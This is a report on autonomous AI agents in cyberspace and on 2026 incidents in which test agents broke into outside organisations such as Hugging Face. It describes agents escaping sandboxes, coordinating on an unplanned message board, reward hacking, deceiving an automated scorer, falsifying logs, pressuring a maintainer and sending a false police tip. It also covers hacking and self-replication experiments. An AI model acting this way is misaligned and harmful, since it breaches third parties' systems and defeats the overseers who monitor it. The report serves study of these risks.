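# Autonomous AI agents in cyberspace: how dangerous they are and whether deploying them can be justified

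## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what makes cyberspace different?

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Where a chatbot would give advice about a broken printer, an agent can log in and change the printer's settings. General-purpose agents reached the market around 2024. As of late 2026, they plan and carry out long jobs on computer networks with little or no human direction, and several have broken into the systems of real organisations without anyone telling them to. Scientists and legal scholars disagree about how dangerous this makes them and whether companies and states can justify using them.

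No agreed test separates agents from other software. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference as one of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more directly it acts instead of advising a person. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker scores low because the human has to carry them out. A program that wins a staged hacking contest scores higher, and one that plans and completes a real intrusion on a single instruction scores high on all four counts.

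### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent mostly produces text. It acts through a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and instructions. Toner and colleagues call this software "scaffolding", another common term. The harness sends the model a written description of the situation, and the model writes back the action it has chosen. A tool carries out that action, the result returns to the model as text, and the cycle repeats.

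Suppose a small charity's sign-up page shows an error instead of a form, and a staff member tells an agent to fix it. The model reads the instruction and a list of its tools, then requests the page. The browser fetches it, and the harness returns the error message to the model. The model then requests the file named in the message. The file uses the old name of a list of countries that someone renamed last week, so the model writes a corrected line and a tool saves it. The model requests the page again, and the form is back. It then submits a test entry to check the form, but no confirmation email arrives. Nobody had reported this fault, and the model must now decide whether fixing it is part of the job.

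Older automation, such as a script, follows steps that somebody wrote down. An agent chooses its next step based on the result of the previous one, and it can take on a sub-goal that its user never mentioned, such as finding out why the email fails. This loop isn't specific to web pages. With other tools and another goal, an agent can use it to search a company's network for a way in.

Early agents were poor at all this. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Long jobs are hard because errors accumulate. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure is about 90%. A good agent does better than this calculation suggests, because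 it sees the result of each action and can often correct its mistakes. But the calculation does explain why a modest gain in reliability can let an agent finish much longer jobs.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent chooses and carries out its steps without a person directing or approving them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the role that remains for the user, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. On the charity's web page they would look roughly like this:

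1. Operator: the staff member does the repair and calls on the agent for help with a line of code. Anything the agent proposes waits for approval.
2. Collaborator: the two divide the work, and the staff member can take over the agent's share at any moment.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the staff member about preferences, such as whether the form should still ask for a phone number.
4. Approver: the agent goes ahead alone, except in situations that someone has marked as risky beforehand, such as a change to the donor database.
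5. Observer: the agent does everything and the staff member can only watch.

At the highest level of autonomy, the charity might tell the agent only to keep the website working and let it set its own sub-goals for days.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its ability, so Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a crude one run unattended all day. If the crude agent's only tool is a calculator, it has a lot of autonomy but can affect very little, so developers can reduce risk by removing tools as well as by adding approvals. Feng and colleagues also suggest that developers keep increasing autonomy because the usual benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes a task accurately on its own.

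*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of definitions and scales, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. This is easy to defend if full autonomy means that a system sets its own ultimate goals. But it seems out of date if full autonomy means the fifth level above, since evaluators already start hundreds of agents at a time and leave each one to work through many steps until it finishes or hits a limit.

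### How long a task late-2026 agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit, is the best-known of those evaluators, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the usual yardstick. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and sets agents the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

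The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and does not directly measure how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A true multi-hour task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

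In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November with far longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

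The 40-hour time horizon is less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times have a systematic error as large as the spread between people, which would put the 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

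There is a bigger gap between test tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Models seem weakest at judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

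Real networks are messier than test tasks, which should slow an agent down. But agents are strongest at tasks where success is easy to check, and much of hacking is like this because it is clear whether the agent has gained access. An agent that is very good at getting past obstacles may still be poor at judging whether it should.

### What counts as deployment

In this report, deployment means giving an agent work that involves access to real systems, whether for customers, inside a company, for a state, or in a test that can reach other people's machines. This is broader than the everyday meaning, release to customers, because an agent can harm outsiders in any of these settings. A hospital whose records are copied by an agent under test is no better off than if the agent had been released, and it never agreed to take part in the test.

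Testers normally rely on a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. A test harms nobody outside while the sandbox holds, but a gap in it turns the test into a deployment, whatever the testers intended. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use "deployment" in its narrower sense but also warn that an agent under development could break out before anyone fields it. Internal use should count as deployment too, because an agent that does a company's daily work may hold credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) and an open internet connection, both of which reach beyond the company. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved OpenAI's agents and led METR to investigate their behaviour.

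### Why cyberspace is different

Cyberspace means connected computers and networks, with the data and services that run on them. A robot tank that stops obeying orders can kill people, but it is one machine in one place, and it eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, or breaks down. Dubber and Lazar compare such an event to an industrial accident. Software can move and strike without fuel, munitions or maintenance, and someone who owns one copy can have a thousand for little more than the price of the computers they run on, which often belong to somebody else.

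Distance hardly matters either. In 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves), spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes, and neither could adapt to the systems it encountered. National borders did nothing to slow them, and police in one country cannot simply enter a data centre in another.

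Cyberattacks are also harder to trace than a tank, which everyone can see. Dubber and Lazar describe offensive cyber tools as cheap and readily deniable, which suits small states and criminals in particular. Defenders often fail to notice even large movements of data. In the breach of the health insurer Anthem and the 2024 leak at AT&T, intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection.

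Cyberspace also suits software that has to navigate on its own, because a program on a network receives messages in well-specified formats, with labels that identify what they are, while a robot on a road must interpret blurred camera images. Dubber and Lazar use this difference to answer the objection that autonomous systems are too brittle to get far. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, since a well-formatted message can still contain false information, and working out what an unfamiliar network is for takes more than reading labels.

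Some of this contrast is overstated. Unlike a worm, an agent needs powerful processors and a good deal of electricity to run its model. Dubber and Lazar concede that delays and limited bandwidth would hamper a model split across scattered machines, but they think well-funded states could solve this engineering problem within a few years. Agents in cyberspace can also affect the physical world. Toner and colleagues note that an agent confined to the internet can still hire people or have goods delivered. Electricity and water supplies also depend on networked computers.

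### Kinds of harm, and how bad they could get

An agent can do harm in three ways that call for different remedies. In misuse, a person uses the agent to cause harm intentionally, as when a criminal sends one to steal a clinic's patient records for ransom. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a charity's agent might delete the donor database after mistaking it for a test copy, and the staff then restore it from a backup. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. A small example would be an agent that has copied itself to machines its owner cannot find and keeps working after the owner tries to shut it down.

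Misuse can turn into loss of control. A state might deliberately release a military AI cyber agent (a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations) against an enemy and then find that it cannot call the agent back.

Writers on AI risk also use two terms, with different meanings, for the worst outcomes. Dubber and Lazar use the jurist Richard Posner's definition of catastrophic risks as "events of low or unknown probability that if they occur inflict enormous losses". Posner adds that a large part of the loss is often not monetary. He places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of his scale, below pandemics and large asteroid strikes.

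Existential risk is a narrower category. In the standard sense, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it is the chance of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. In debates about AI, such damage usually means that humanity loses control over its future for good. The harm has to be permanent to count as existential. If agents shut down a continent's power grids for two months, very large numbers of people might die, but the survivors would rebuild, so the event would be catastrophic without being existential. An existential outcome could also come about without a catastrophe, at least in theory. Some researchers worry that humans will gradually lose influence over the economy and the state as AI systems take over more of the work, without any single disaster.

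## What have agents already done without being told to?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises inside a sandbox. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. This is the best-documented case of agents breaking into a real organisation on their own initiative, and the events leading to it had begun two months earlier.

### From a stray note to a break-in

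OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to May 8, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. It kept looking for a way around the restriction and failed to get online, but its attempts left a stray file on a server that many agents shared.

On May 12 another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note on that server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26 agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

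Clearer warnings followed. On June 26, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the shared server. A security tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced it to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents carried on until their traffic brought the server down late on July 4. This time responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, fixed the security flaws they knew about and replaced the server with a clean copy. The tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were exchanging messages.

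Agents were back on the internet by July 8, and that day they set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10 one of them shared working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Early on July 11 agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single program to having administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together.

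In all, the agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data and took credentials for other internal services, including the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a system run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and stored their files in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

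OpenAI did not stop any of this. A large share of the agents stopped running at once early on July 12, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems, which agents had also entered by then. On July 20 its investigators matched stolen credentials to the ones Hugging Face had reported, and on July 21 OpenAI made its role public. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI later shut down the main model involved and that an advocacy group sued the company over the intrusion in September.

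### Why the agents did it

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each asks an agent to break into a program using one given vulnerability and retrieve a secret string as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be done because the vulnerability does not let anyone in. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

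An agent with an impossible task could still pass by cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Most of what they did afterwards was meant to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

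OpenAI used no such scorer and did not check how an agent had obtained its string. The agents could have cheated their way to full marks by submitting the strings, without the intrusion.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, and AI developers have struggled with it for at least a decade. OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it. The training process rewarded the perfect match, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the training runs and found that this kind of cheating had increased as they went on.

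The main model's persistence made this worse. OpenAI had trained it, an internal research model never meant for release, to keep working for a long time without giving up. Users usually want this, but on an impossible task a persistent agent runs out of legitimate things to try while it still has plenty of time left. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

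The agents also influenced one another. METR looked at 533 agents that were on the board before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when given a tool for it, and it believes the habit carried over to settings where they were supposed to work alone.

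These figures do not show how a typical agent would behave. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and most had found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

### How far the two reports agree

OpenAI invited outsiders in before it had finished its own investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had access to the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading.

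The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. That model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the internal research model ran the rest. The investigators caught the analysis agents making mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and expect they missed others. They also could not rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

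OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that it has marked every cut that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI responded. METR has argued that a proper search for root causes could take weeks or months and would require researchers to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody outside OpenAI has published such a study of this incident, so the account of how training produced the behaviour still comes from the company itself.

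The two reports agree on the main events but differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks most of them wanted to understand the scorer. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it labeled about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR's staff did not check these labels closely, and the same stolen file could have served both purposes, so the gap between the accounts may be small. It still matters for prevention, because an agent that wants answers should stop once it has them, and these agents had a way to produce the answers but kept going to make the cheating look honest.

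The reports also differ on the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, while METR found small falsified entries, which were apparently tests, in about 7% of the transcripts.

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, an explanation that looked more plausible in the summer than it does now. The company disclosed six further incidents in September (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI and Anthropic were also examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios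 report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Many of these may be trivial, but by then OpenAI had paused training its most capable models for the second time since July.

### Cases at other developers and testers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and announced on July 30 that it had found three intrusions into outside systems. The intrusions involved six test runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which a connection might have been possible, so the figure is not the chance that a connected agent attacks someone.

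The first search also missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four intrusions happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been led to believe they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site where programmers download code.

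In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It says no harm resulted.

The institute replayed this case to study it further. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Its ability to recognise the harm therefore did little to restrain it while it was working on a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell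 how much of the improvement would carry over to a real job.

Agents have also taken unintended actions without breaking into a network. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models taking such actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune covered the incident in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic called the overall impact of its models' actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

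Meta and Google have also confirmed intrusions, as reported by CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Four of the leading American developers have now had an agent enter a real company's systems during a test, so it is hard to attribute the problem to one company's training methods or one careless security team.

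### What the counts can and cannot tell us

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the most careful list of smaller incidents, with 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of AI companies' models, 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its new models, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR began the list for a risk assessment covering February and March 2026, before the July intrusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that assessment, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

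METR grades each of the 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 cases, the agent did both to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests, and the public cases depend on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic supplied 21 of the public cases, which may reflect its openness more than its models' behaviour. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the list more relevant to ordinary use.

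*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, uses a looser method and has far more reports. It collects 3,607 complaints that users posted online, which nobody has verified. An AI sorted them and rated about 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe. Neither collection shows how often agents misbehave, because neither includes a count of the jobs that went well.

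### How the cases compare

In the most serious incidents, testers had asked the agents to hack a practice target, and the agents did something close to that to a real one, which makes these cases look less strange. But the false police tip was not a break-in, and METR believes that most of its 24 public cases happened during real use. Hacking exercises therefore seem to explain the form the harm took better than they explain why the agents overstepped.

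The evidence that the target was real was much stronger in some cases than in others. Anthropic's testers had placed the models in a supposed simulation, which left some room for an honest mistake, although Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. There was very little room for such a mistake at Hugging Face, where one agent wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server" and another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope before adding, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

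A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, although METR thinks the same agent probably took part in the break-in. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

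The harm so far has been limited. Hugging Face had private code and data copied and had to replace stolen credentials, and the police received some spam. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, places recent incidents at Level 2 on the institute's five-level scale for loss of control, which starts at Level 0 for normal operation. The damage was limited partly because the agents were seeking information, and destroying things would not have helped them get it. One agent had a key it could have used to delete machines running Hugging Face's service, but it chose not to for ethical reasons. An agent might not show the same restraint if disabling its target made its task easier, and these cases don't show whether it would.

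Detection was slow almost everywhere. OpenAI noticed eight days after its agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, and even then the alert was about its own systems. Hugging Face, the victim, was faster. The false tip took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. The UK institute had no dedicated system for monitoring its test as it ran, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Developers found several of these cases only by searching old records, so unsearched records could contain others.

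### Misaligned behaviour or faulty containment?

There are two ways to explain these incidents. The agents may have been misaligned, meaning they acted against the intentions of the people who built or directed them, or the testers may simply have failed to contain software they had told to hack.

Considerable evidence supports the containment explanation. OpenAI's agents had unsolvable tasks, a badly isolated server and none of the safeguards that protect its commercial products. Anthropic's models were online only because someone had misconfigured a test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave agents the harness and standing instructions from its products, and their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If better instructions make that much difference, the July tests may be weak evidence about the agents that customers use.

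But a gap in a sandbox explains how an agent could reach an outside system, not why the agent attacked it. At OpenAI the agents made the gap themselves, and the first of them was trying to get out in May, while the sandbox still held. Poor containment explains even less in the UK case, because the institute had switched the internet on and the agents had nothing to escape from. Some of the institute's prompts were misconfigured, but Scientific American reports that in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so this behavior doesn't require an impossible task. In the replay, the model attacked just as often when researchers told it that the victim was real, so a mistaken belief that the victim wasn't real doesn't explain the attacks either.

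Anthropic's four intrusions fit the containment explanation best, but the company also blames its models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The admission carries some weight because Anthropic could more easily have blamed a misconfigured test than its own product.

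The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow kind of misalignment, in which agents disregarded limits that stood between them and a finished task. Nothing in the two reports shows them pursuing a larger aim of their own, and METR found that when they planned to deceive, the target was nearly always an automated check and very rarely a person. This makes the behavior less alarming, but agents can do damage without a larger aim. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that an agent's restraint depends heavily on the instructions around it. If so, that restraint is weakest in the research settings where developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

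Neither explanation covers what the people in charge did. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using a shared server as a message board and a route to other machines, but they let the test continue.

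## Can an agent break into defended systems, copy itself and survive?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost access once the company locked them out. To be much harder to stop, an agent would need to break into systems that their owners have tried to secure, copy itself to other machines, and survive attempts to remove it. Self-replication means installing the agent's model and harness on another machine, where the copy runs independently. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, with very different results.

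Most of the experiments below measure whether an agent can attack, not whether it would do so on its own, because the researchers instructed it to attack. A model that can copy itself may never try unless told to, in which case the danger comes from the people who tell it.

### Breaking into a hardened network

Much of the evidence on breaking in comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

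AISI had planted a weak route into that network for models to find, but its hardest range, Zero Energy, has none (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents received nothing but one objective, to gain administrator control of the research systems.

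*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and one run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 less than one time in 20.

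The agents also formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and it makes it less likely that the agents were only replaying known attacks.

But the network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, only automated security software. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency got into two real organisations. A water facility quickly isolated them and shut the attempt down, while a government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. AISI's result may be a fair guide to how an agent would do against the government organisation, but it is little guide to the water facility.

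The agents also started with more access than AISI intended. An error in the network's setup let them reach protected internal services without first taking over one of the company's outward-facing machines. They still had to defeat the protections inside, but the test can't show how often they would have got through the stage they skipped.

Zorz lists further limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public would not get the same performance. The network's software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and one built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten, ageing systems. Cloud security tools would have given the agents more defences to get past, but careless users and forgotten systems would have given them more ways in.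 AISI added that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the agents' results.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had reached a more cautious conclusion in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but failed against fully hardened ones. Both findings could be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had no defenders. Together they suggest that careful design alone no longer keeps the best agents out, and that it remains uncertain how those agents would fare if alert people were also defending the system.

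### What a "Critical" cyber rating means

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which links those abilities to safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and develop working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

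OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors "High", one level below Critical. For GPT-6 Astra, it at first wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. AISI thinks its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. The test is mainly relevant to the second way of qualifying as Critical, because the agents had a single goal and worked out the attack themselves. A test on a simulated network can't show whether a model could find zero-days across many real critical systems.

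The rating does not describe what the model tends to do, and it does not prevent a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two weeks before AISI published its results. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything its agents do, including their written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, and a determined attacker can make many.

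### How researchers came to test self-replication

The idea of testing whether an AI system could spread by itself predates capable agents. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, grouped the skills of acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new problems under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked in the evaluations team that later became METR.

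*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, taking a model's weights (its trained parameters) out of a secured system, getting a copy to run on new machines, and keeping it there for a long time. In one task that AISI describes, the agent has to pass a simple identity check with invented documents, as it might need to do to open a bank account. In another, it has to make a copy that can copy itself.

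None of the five models in the study posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded at many of the tasks it involves. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This measure is generous, because an agent with a 7% chance of success on each try would meet it, and an intruder on a real network may not get ten tries. Scores on separate tasks also do not show whether an agent can complete all of them in a row.

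Pan and colleagues (2025) tested only whether an agent could copy itself. They gave it direct access to the destination machine, so it didn't have to break in. An agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), succeeded in 70% of attempts.

### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported tests that combined breaking into a machine with self-copying. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one prompt and a target machine with a single vulnerability. The agent had to find the flaw, take over the machine, move a model and its harness there, and start them up. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table gives their results for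 the first target and leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Working copies / runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 47 | 0% |
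| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 / 48 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model instead, because their own weights sit on their developers' servers, which the agents could not reach in this experiment. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can take over an easy target and set up another developer's model there. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which Palisade did not test.

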